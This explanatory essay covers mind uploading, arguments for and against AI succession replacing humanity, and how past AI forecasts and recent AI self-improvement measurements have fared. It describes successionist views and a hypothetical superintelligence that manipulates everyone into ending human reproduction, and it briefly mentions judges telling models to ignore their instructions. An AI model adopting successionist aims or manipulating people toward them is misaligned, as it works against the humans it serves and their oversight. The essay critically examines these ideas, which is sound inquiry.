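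Researchers need recordings from a living brain to learn how strongly each cell responds and what chemicals affect it, because a wiring map does not show either. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. Moravec's imagined surgeon reads structure and activity from the same tissue at the same time, whereas real laboratories record a living animal, then kill it and slice its brain to map the wiring. They seldom have good data of both kinds from one individual. Present methods are therefore much closer to a scan that destroys the original than to a gradual transfer in an awake patient.

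Models of the worm, which has 302 neurons, reproduce a few basic behaviours in a simulated body. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had connected one of these models to a virtual fly. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work.

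That link can produce most of the behaviour by itself. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues attached the wiring map of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, and the researchers called the result "biologically meaningless". That autumn, enthusiasts posted videos of a virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run all the way from sensation to movement.

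Larger models exist, but they do not copy any individual brain. A simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Its builders used databases about mouse cells and their connections, so it represents a typical mouse cortex. The simulation is useful for studying epilepsy, but uploading a mouse would require reproducing the connections that distinguish it from other mice.

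### What an experiment could settle

Experiments can show how much detail a copy needs. Researchers do not know whether a model must include hormones, supporting cells or particular proteins, but they can find out by leaving these out of models of worms and flies and checking what goes wrong. They could test human uploads by asking about events that living witnesses remember but no record mentions. An impersonator would have to guess, while an emulation should remember about as well as the original did.

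Surgeons could also test Chalmers's assumption that electronic parts can do everything nerve cells do. If patients began to complain that colours were fading, either the parts would be inadequate or consciousness would have effects that the parts could not reproduce. If nobody complained, the result would fit Chalmers's view, but Searle had predicted the same reports from people who were going blind. Moravec's button has the same limitation, because it can reveal a faulty program, but a good program makes the patient say "no difference" whatever has happened to her experience.

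Platt reports that Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a machine was not conscious if it seemed to be and said that it was. Nobody could prove it either way. Theories of consciousness may offer indirect evidence, since scientists can test them on people who report what they experience. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and a brain simulated on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness. Functionalist theories imply that it could have as much as the original. Even a theory that passed every test on human beings would have been tested only on brains, so applying it to a computer would still take some faith.

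No experiment could show whether Anna herself had survived, because people who disagree about that still expect the same results. The upload will say that it remembers lying down and is delighted to have woken up, even if it is only a copy. Volunteering would not help Anna find out, because if she did not survive, she could not learn that she had been wrong.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that a healthy person should refuse to be uploaded. If uploading works, she gains speed and a longer life, but medicine may offer some of that to people who keep their brains. If it doesn't work, she dies. The argument is much weaker for someone like Bernal's physiologist, whose body is failing and who would lose only his last few days.

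## Would a better successor justify the end of humanity?

A person who thinks she would not survive uploading has a good reason to refuse it. A successionist can agree that she would die and still think the world would be better with the machine in her place. Different successionists appeal to evolution, say that nobody can prevent machines from replacing people, argue that machines would have better lives than people, or argue that it is unfair to prefer human beings merely because they are human. These arguments have different weaknesses, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the others.

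### Evolution's next step

The argument from evolution has three parts:

1. Evolution has produced more and more intelligent beings, from microbes to humans.
2. Intelligent machines are the next stage.
3. People should welcome the next stage of evolution.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped develop reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from reward. In *The future of AI*, a summary of a talk, he describes AI as possibly "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He thinks that if it is, people should embrace it with courage and pride.

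The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, had attacked this kind of reasoning in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 lecture at Oxford. He thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew colder, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic organisms, but their survival would not make them better than oaks. He also pointed out that murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. In his view, a society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, as a gardener protects plants from weeds.

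Julian Huxley argued in a 1943 lecture at Oxford that evolution has a direction that can guide ethics. But he could call the growth of awareness progress only because he already valued awareness. Likewise, successionists can call the replacement of humanity by more intelligent machines progress only if they already value intelligence. Even if evolution explains how such machines arose, it doesn't show that intelligence matters more than kindness or happiness.

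Thomas Huxley's reply doesn't show that succession would be bad, either. A gardener may decide that a new plant is better than the old ones, but he needs a reason other than its ability to spread.

*A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses similar reasoning to argue for keeping humanity. It relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The essay also imagines "Ants 2.0", which are about as intelligent as pigeons but lack some of the instincts of ordinary ants, to show that survival may depend on more than intelligence. The Lindy effect is weak evidence here, because for most of their history people had no weapons that could destroy civilisation. But the ant example is a fair warning to anyone who wants intelligence to last, since a newly designed mind has no record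 of survival.

### If nobody can stop it

In 2023 Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession", in which he quoted Moravec and said that people should not resist succession but embrace it and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
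2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason is true but does not rule out cooperation. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no world government could force them to. An agreement on AI would be harder, because industry could find substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence might lose a great deal. The fourth reason fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than human politics, where the cleverest people seldom run governments. Superintelligent machines might be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, so Sutton may be right, but his conclusion is less certain than he suggests.

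Even if all four are true, they don't show that machines will replace people, because Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to "augmented humans". He therefore counts both Moravec's robots and More's self-improving people as successors, although someone who dreads the robots might look forward to becoming an augmented human.

People don't have to welcome something just because it is inevitable. Everyone will die, but doctors still try to delay death and make it less painful. If succession will happen whatever people do, their support is unnecessary. If their support would bring it sooner or change its form, they still have choices to make, and they need reasons other than its inevitability to make them.

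Sutton partly accepts this. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and he gave other reasons for being positive about it. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a success in that effort. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life, in which intelligent beings design one another instead of reproducing. He thinks people can choose to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

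Patel replied that calling the machines part of humanity would not make them safe, because the Nazis were human too. Sutton answered that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and that most people have never had much control over the world. But a bad state of affairs does not justify accepting whatever replaces it. As Patel pointed out, a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

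Later in the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people who refuse it would have to live with it anyway.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), relies on neither evolution nor inevitability. He argues that people should replace themselves because their successors could have better lives:

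1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
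4. The land, energy and materials that support human beings could support artificial beings with much better lives.
5. People should therefore bring about the extinction of humanity and devote its resources to these beings.

Shiller uses climate change to support the third premise. Suppose people today keep polluting because it makes them richer. Over time, this changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people living in 2200 would not have existed under a cleaner policy. The pollution has not made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Yet most people think polluting is wrong, which suggests we should care about the well-being of future people whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit, there is also a strong reason to make it much better with a small sacrifice.

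In Shiller's proposal, humanity could disappear as people chose to have artificial children instead of biological ones, or as each generation became smaller than the last. He calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do", though he does not claim that people have a strict obligation to do it. He does not propose killing anyone or forbidding people to have children.

The end of humanity might do much more harm than he expects. Many people want children and grandchildren, and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people's lives would lose much of their meaning if they knew humanity was about to end. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for example, may have little reason to continue if there will soon be nobody to cure. But John Danaher, a philosopher at Galway in Ireland, argues that artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful by continuing human-like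 lives after them. This might satisfy a mathematician whose successors could use her theorems, but it would help the cancer researcher less if those successors could not get cancer.

Shiller considers the objection that people could improve themselves instead. He expects that designing a new kind of being would be easier than repairing an old one, and notes that even perfect human beings would need food and space. His second point makes the argument depend on a shortage of resources. If machines can live in the asteroid belt, as Moravec expected, people could create them there without giving up the Earth, and Shiller's argument would support building the machines but not ending humanity.

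He also answers the objection that the world is better for having many kinds of beings in it. He says that artificial beings might differ from one another more than people do, and that a small number of humans could be kept for variety. But then humanity would not be extinct. The remaining humans might live much like the people in Bernal's "human zoo", depending on other beings to decide how many of them there should be.

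Shiller acknowledges that readers may find his paper's conclusion unacceptable and so treat the argument as a reductio of its assumptions. A sceptic could reject the assumption about consciousness, but Shiller warns that someone who objects only on that ground would have to reconsider if the machines turned out to be conscious.

### Eight billion people and eighty billion machines

The successors Shiller describes have better lives than people, but some theories would favour successors with worse lives if there were enough of them. Suppose 80 billion machine minds could replace 8 billion people. On a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, each person has a welfare of 50 and each machine 40.

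| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 billion | 80 billion |
| Average welfare | 50 | 40 |
| Total welfare | 400 billion | 3,200 billion |

On the total view, the machines' world is better because it contains eight times as much welfare as the people's world. On the average view, the people's world is better because its average welfare is 50, compared with 40 for the machines. Someone who thinks that what matters is the welfare of those who already exist will also prefer the people's world, since existing people gain nothing from the machines' happiness.

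On another approach, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some minimum. If the minimum is 20, each person adds 30 and each machine adds 20, so the machines still have the higher total, 1,600 billion to 240 billion. If the minimum is 45, the people have the higher total, because each machine makes the world worse. The totals are equal when the minimum is about 39, but no experiment can show where to set it.

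The total view also implies that four trillion simpler machines, each with a welfare of 1, should replace the 80 billion, because their total welfare would be 4,000 billion. Parfit called this kind of result, in which a huge population whose lives are barely worth living outranks a smaller one whose lives are very good, the "repugnant conclusion". But the average view is no better, since it implies that a single machine with a welfare of 51 would be preferable to all 8 billion people.

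If the machines feel nothing, their total is zero, and the human outcome is better on both the total and average views. Someone who is unsure can take the total the machines would have if conscious and multiply it by the chance that they are. At one in eight, the expected total is 400 billion, the same as the people's. Anyone who takes the total view and thinks the chance is higher should therefore prefer the machines, even if the machines are probably not conscious. Many people would reject that bet because, if the machines turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to regret it or try again.

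These figures also assume that only one population can exist. If the machines could live elsewhere, keeping both would give a total of 3,600 billion, more than either alone. The total view supports ending humanity only if people are using resources that would produce more welfare in machines.

The table also leaves out how humanity ends. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres considers extinction bad mainly because the process may involve terror, suffering and early death, so a gradual and voluntary end might not be bad at all. Others think the greatest loss would come afterwards, when nobody is left to enjoy the future.

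The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who accepted the total view, belonged to the second group. Torres quotes his statement that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But Sidgwick's reason was the loss of future happiness, which would not apply if happy machines took our place. Someone who fears extinction for this reason may therefore be willing to accept succession.

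### A worthy successor

The podcaster Daniel Faggella says the machine that succeeds humanity should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He has suggested that it should be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of experience. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his series about such successors, Faggella describes the aim as working out which futures humanity should prefer. *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a conversation with the writer Robert Wright, discusses whether it matters that an AI can feel and which forms of succession people should avoid.

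Faggella's view is more cautious than the one in Sutton's 2023 talk, because it gives people grounds to reject a powerful machine that is cruel or has no conscious experience. But it would be hard to check whether a machine meets Faggella's conditions, since nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness and people would have to judge a mind much more capable than their own. An unworthy machine that was very good at persuasion could make people glad to hand over the future to it. Good's docile machine raised a similar problem.

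The second condition is also disputable. A mind that keeps developing may become something its makers would not have approved of, and its abilities are valuable only if it uses them well. Someone who cares most about love or justice could reasonably prefer a kind and stable civilisation to one that keeps inventing new forms of experience.

### The charge of speciesism

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it well known in his campaign for animals. Both compared speciesism to racism. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism in an argument about machines.

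The charge has a sound basis. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that some possible artificial beings would not differ from people in any morally relevant way. Such beings would deserve similar moral consideration, whatever they were made of. Their creators would probably owe them more than they owe human strangers, because the creators would be responsible for their existence.

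But similar consideration does not mean that machines should replace people. The equal worth of French and German people would not justify replacing the population of France with Germans merely because the Germans would be a little happier. A machine may have a claim to protection once it exists, but it has no claim to be created. The argument also applies to humans, because dismissing a person for being made of flesh would be as prejudiced as dismissing a machine for being made of silicon.

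Sutton's charge is more convincing when he applies it to how people treat machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that using powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. If the systems can suffer or have purposes of their own, this is a serious objection to Moravec's plan for robots without a vote. But people could also avoid this wrong by not building such machines.

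The British philosopher Bernard Williams offered a more radical reply in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that people can favour human beings without believing that humans are especially important to the universe. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Humans are important to other humans, and "he's a human being" is an ordinary reason for helping someone. He thought racism worked differently, because racists usually claimed that their victims were stupid or dangerous and seldom said openly that skin colour alone justified how they treated people.

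Williams then imagined that benevolent, intelligent aliens arrive and conclude, perhaps correctly by some neutral standard, that the world would be better if they managed it and got rid of us. A person who thinks morality is completely impartial may have to help them. Williams thought the appropriate question was "Which side are you on?" In his view, a human who helped the aliens would have misunderstood what ethics is for, because human ethics begins with human lives and attachments.

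This reply explains why a parent can refuse to give up her child's future to machines without first having a theory of value. However, a nationalist can also ask which side someone is on, and people have done terrible things out of loyalty. Williams did not think loyalty to humanity excused cruelty to animals, so the reply is compatible with treating machines decently. The reply is strongest when machines threaten people who want to live, and much weaker as a reason to keep machines off land that nobody is using.

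Humanity might also be the wrong group to be loyal to. Someone who had lived happily with a machine for forty years might count it as part of her side, just as people count friends from other countries. Williams's argument would then depend on which relationships people develop rather than on biology.

### Weizenbaum and Joy

Joseph Weizenbaum was one of the first computer scientists to argue that people should refuse some uses of machines, however well the machines worked. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs with patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that what computers ought to do is a separate question from what they can do. He thought people should not let a computer judge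 them, even if it could reach the same verdict as a human judge.

Weizenbaum believed that people acquire wisdom by living a human life, in which they start as helpless infants, depend on others, love them and eventually face death. A machine would have a different history, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human problems. He believed that even a machine that outperformed people at every task could not take over what they did, because friendship and justice are relationships between people and not merely tasks.

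This is a strong argument against letting machines make certain decisions for people. It is weaker against Shiller, who only needs machines to have good lives of their own, not to understand us. A whale's mind may also be alien to human problems, but the whale can still suffer or flourish.

Platt reports that Weizenbaum compared *Mind Children* to *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a boy, so he probably did not make the comparison lightly. It is unfair as a description of Moravec's feelings, since he hated nobody and wanted people to enjoy a comfortable retirement. But it identifies a real danger, because people who believe that a group is outdated and will soon disappear anyway may find it easier to accept what happens to it.

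Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed a more general refusal in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000). Talking to Kurzweil and reading Moravec's *Robot* had alarmed him. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because an engineered germ or a self-copying robot can multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. A small group might also be able to make such a germ or robot without rare materials or a large factory.

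Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He wanted international inspections, and he wanted scientists to refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. He also rejected the comforting idea that people would live on by merging with machines, saying that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

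The history of biological weapons supports both Joy and his critics. Most countries joined a treaty against them, which shows that governments can give up a technology they fear. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Intelligent machines would be harder to give up than biological weapons because they have many profitable uses. A government could perhaps tell a hospital's computer from a machine capable of replacing humanity, but it might not know where to draw the line between them until someone had already built the dangerous kind.

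Relinquishment also has a drawback if Shiller is right that artificial beings could have wonderful lives, because a world that never builds them loses something. Joy could reply that nobody suffers from never having existed, while the people the machines might kill are already alive.

### Nobody has agreed

Even someone who accepts all of Shiller's premises may object that nobody has asked the people who would disappear. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would improve the patient's life, and here the improvement would go to somebody else. A majority vote would not solve the problem, because a majority can choose a tax rate for everyone but has no right to decide that other people should die or have no children.

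Extinction would leave people no chance to change their minds. That makes it different from the steam engine, which successionists can cite as an earlier change to everyone's life that nobody consented to. People could adapt to the steam engine, go on having children and later regulate the factories. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, describes the usual forecast as a combination of people turning themselves into machines and people losing an evolutionary competition. Only those who turned themselves into machines would have consented.

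Shiller tries to avoid this objection by making replacement voluntary, which is decisive on some moral theories. Torres cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that if a principle allowing extinction caused no involuntary harm, nobody could reasonably reject it, so the extinction would not be wrong.

A voluntary end to humanity is possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. Torres notes estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 members to have enough genetic diversity to survive. Even 40,000 is only one in 200,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If that many lived together and continued to have children, humanity could survive. A successionist would then have to either overrule them or give up on extinction.

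Consent also has to come from people who understand what they are agreeing to. Torres imagines a superintelligent machine that persuades everyone to stop having children. If it used good arguments and nobody felt pressured, a person who cares only about suffering and early death might have no objection. But if it used its knowledge of human psychology to manipulate people, their agreement would mean very little, and they might not be able to tell the manipulation from good arguments.

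### Why the view spreads

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why people would come to accept such a view, whether or not it is true. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, starts from the idea that people dislike holding beliefs that conflict with one another. A story that removes the conflict can spread because it is comforting. He lists five sources of tension:

- People who build AI want to see themselves as good, but many know the arguments that it could be disastrous.
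- The prospect of machines doing everything better than people is sad.
- The possibility of a catastrophe is frightening to think about.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Technology has usually made life better, which makes it hard to believe that this technology could make it much worse.

The belief that machines are humanity's rightful heirs relieves all five. People who hold it can see the engineer as a hero and the end of humanity as another kind of progress. Kulveit points out that people can assemble the belief from ideas they already have, such as guilt about how humans have treated animals, Moravec's comparison of robots with children, and the expectation that moral concern will keep expanding. He adds that chatbots may also spread parts of it, because a program that claims to be conscious can win people's sympathy.

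The explanation is plausible, and surveys could test part of it. Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI, so successionism should be more common among them than among similar engineers in other industries. The surveys would have to account for people who joined the AI industry because they already held the view.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he says that his account of how it spreads is not meant to refute it. Comforting beliefs can be true, and a patient's relief at hearing that her tumour is harmless is no reason to doubt her doctor. The same method could also explain why people reject successionism, since it is comforting to believe that one's own species is irreplaceable. Still, the account gives an engineer who finds successionism attractive a reason to recheck its premises, especially if the view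 also makes his job seem heroic.

In an appendix, Kulveit argues against the view itself. One of his arguments is that earlier generations struggled to bring us here and extinction would betray them. Minsky had used the same struggle to argue for building robots, because otherwise the effort might be wasted. Appeals to our ancestors' sacrifices can support either conclusion, so they do not help much in choosing between them. Kulveit is more persuasive when he says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some future form of succession might be good, then act as if this justified whatever form is likely to arrive. Shiller's paper assumes that people can design their successors carefully and choose their traits, so it does not support replacing humanity with machines that companies build in a hurry and do not understand.

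### What agreement would require

People on opposite sides of this question may seem to agree because they define "humanity" differently. Torres points out that Bostrom once defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, a machine that killed every human being might count as humanity, so "human extinction" would not have happened. Two people could both promise to prevent human extinction, one meaning that there should always be people and the other that there should always be intelligence. To find out whether they agree, they would have to specify whether they meant our species or any successor they considered valuable.

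They would also need a shared way of judging whether a machine was conscious and how well its life was going. Even then, they might disagree about whether 80 billion good lives are worth more than 8 billion better ones. Settling that would not persuade someone who shares Williams's view that more welfare does not give machines the right to replace people who object. To persuade that person, a successionist would have to offer an arrangement that the people concerned could refuse.

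They could agree to wait without settling any of this. If a machine civilisation would last a billion years, starting it a century later would shorten its history by one ten-millionth. If the extra century raised the chance that the machines would have good lives by only one in a thousand, the expected gain would be about ten thousand times the loss. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003 about colonising space. This reasoning gives successionists who take the total view a strong reason to be patient, unless they think humanity is likely to destroy itself while it waits.

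An opponent of succession could accept the same delay for a different reason, since it would let everyone now alive finish their lives and have children if they wished. But the opponent and the supporter would disagree about what should happen at the end of the century if the machines proved conscious, happy and kind and some people still opposed succession.

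## How the forecasts have fared

Turing, Good, Moravec and Vinge all gave dates for their predictions, and most of those dates have passed or are close. Their predictions mix three claims that can be true or false separately: that machines will surpass people at particular tasks, that machines will take over the work of improving machines, and that machines will replace humanity.

### The dates and the results

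| Forecaster | What he predicted, and by when | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | In about fifty years, computers with a storage of about 10⁹ binary digits will play the imitation game so well that an average judge has no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes | Missed; larger machines reached the 70 per cent mark about 25 years late |
| Turing, 1950 | By 2000, people will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | Missed |
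| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer will do 10 trillion calculations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer will do so by 2030 | Met, both early |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines will be people's intellectual equals by 2040 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Within thirty years, people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | Untestable |
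| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he would be surprised by any other date | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines will match the brain's processing power and memory in the 2020s | Met for processing power, open for memory |

Good stated a probability, so one failed forecast does not prove that his judgement was poor. If he thought the chance was 60 per cent, he would expect such forecasts to fail four times in ten.

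Vinge's claim about technological means cannot be disproved, because people can have the means to do something without doing it. Vinge will have been right if someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029 with methods that existed in 2023, but if nobody ever builds one, his supporters can still say that the means were there.

Vernor Vinge said that if he was wrong about the Singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complicated chips. The speed of individual processors did level off in about 2005, but mainly because faster ones ran too hot. Manufacturers got round the problem by putting more processors on each chip.

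### Turing's game

Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 is unusually easy to check because it includes two figures, five minutes and 70 per cent. According to *Who are you?* (2026), these figures belong only to that prediction, which is separate from the Turing test, though people often treat them as the test's pass mark.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Participants took turns as the judge and as the person being judged. The machines were ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, and three recent language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text.

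Two of the models played under two sets of instructions. The first was little more than to convince the judge that they were human. The second added the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes slang without full stops and doesn't know much about the world. The results cover 1,023 games.

| Machine | Judge picked the machine | Judge picked the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
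| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen asked whether judges could do better than guessing. This is a harder standard for the machine than Turing's, which allows judges to be right up to 70 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4.5 and Llama with a persona met the harder standard in both groups of judges. Without the persona, both models still met Turing's standard overall, though the students were right slightly more than 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because they could ask about life on their own campus.

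The machines needed much more storage than the 10⁹ binary digits Turing expected. Llama 3.1 contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at the usual 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times that much.

The games also tested a narrower ability than Turing had in mind. His sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but the judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Half the games had eight messages or fewer. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because it was rude and they expected a modern AI to be polite. Judges were most often right when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a trick such as telling it to ignore its instructions.

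Judges may do better with more time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran the game with no time limit. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and only one mistook the language model for the person. Jones and Bergen count this among the tests of older models, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. The result is a reason not to conclude that machines can pass for people indefinitely, though it doesn't count against a prediction about five minutes.

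### A brain's worth of computing

Moravec's forecasts about hardware did much better than anyone's forecasts about intelligence. In 1998 he based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists had a fairly good idea of what it does. It detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The calculation goes:

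- 1 million patches × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions for each image.
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 million instructions a second for the retina.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 100 trillion instructions a second.

The third step is the most doubtful. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times as many nerve cells, so scaling by cell count gives one trillion. In 1988 Moravec used a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave his earlier figure of 10 trillion. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a hundredfold error moves the date by only about ten years.

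In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, at a list price of $1,999. Its rated peak is about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second, slightly more than Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. His 1988 forecasts also came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktops for about $5 million and measured its speed at just over 10 trillion operations a second. By 2021 a $329 graphics card had a higher rated peak than that.

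The comparison favors Moravec. A graphics card reaches its peak only when it does thousands of similar calculations at once, whereas he was counting general-purpose instructions. He also put the brain's memory at about 100 million megabytes, some 3,000 times what the RTX 5090 holds. Cheap disks can store that much, but they can't deliver it to the processor nearly as fast as a brain uses its memories.

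His hardware forecast succeeded because he extended a trend that engineers had recorded for decades, the steady fall in the price of computing. Nobody had a similar trend to extend for intelligence, so his date of 2040 for machines that equal people also assumes that software will keep pace with hardware.

### Why capable robots did not follow

In the early 1990s Moravec told Blair that engineers could already build good legged and wheeled machines with good sensors. He said robots were still rare because "the computation isn't up to it". In *Robot* he forecast machines with roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. The computing power came on time, but most home robots on sale in 2010 were vacuum cleaners.

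One reason is that his calculation covers only how fast a machine must run the brain's program, not what the program is. Programmers knew how to detect edges, but they did not know how to recognise a half-hidden cup or decide where to grip it. They eventually made progress by having machines learn these skills, and learning a skill takes far more computing than using it. At 100 trillion operations a second, a machine would do about 10²³ operations in thirty years. Meta used about 400 times as many to train Llama 3.1 to write, without teaching it physical tasks such as carrying a tray.

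Language models could also learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hard fingers press on cups and door handles. A robot has to collect much of this information by handling real objects, which is slow and sometimes breaks them. Simulations can speed this up, but a simulated cup may not slip the way a real one does.

Moravec had noticed part of the problem himself. He wrote in *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He thought this was because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. Others later called this contrast Moravec's paradox. It suggests that machines would surpass mathematicians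 before they surpassed cleaners, so a forecast of "human-level" machines can come true for one job long before another.

Power is a more ordinary obstacle. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the RTX 5090 can draw 575, which would soon drain a robot's battery. The robot could send its calculations to a distant computer, but the answer may come too late to stop it from falling.

### Machines that help to build machines

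Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin with an ultraintelligent machine. AI companies now measure how much their existing systems, which are not ultraintelligent in his sense, contribute to building the next ones. Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement"). This is a large change in who writes the code, but it is weaker evidence of a change in who decides what the code should do, because a model can write code to a person's instructions.

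In *Research acceleration*, an update on its own research, OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish whole tasks without human help. Agents are programs that carry out a job in many steps. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when watching over a training run, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

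Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the rise may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, since people who learn what an agent is good at will stop giving it jobs it fails. Infobae also reports that for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said his idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

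The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published on 17 November 2026, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches that threshold roughly when it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, even if it cannot build its successor alone.

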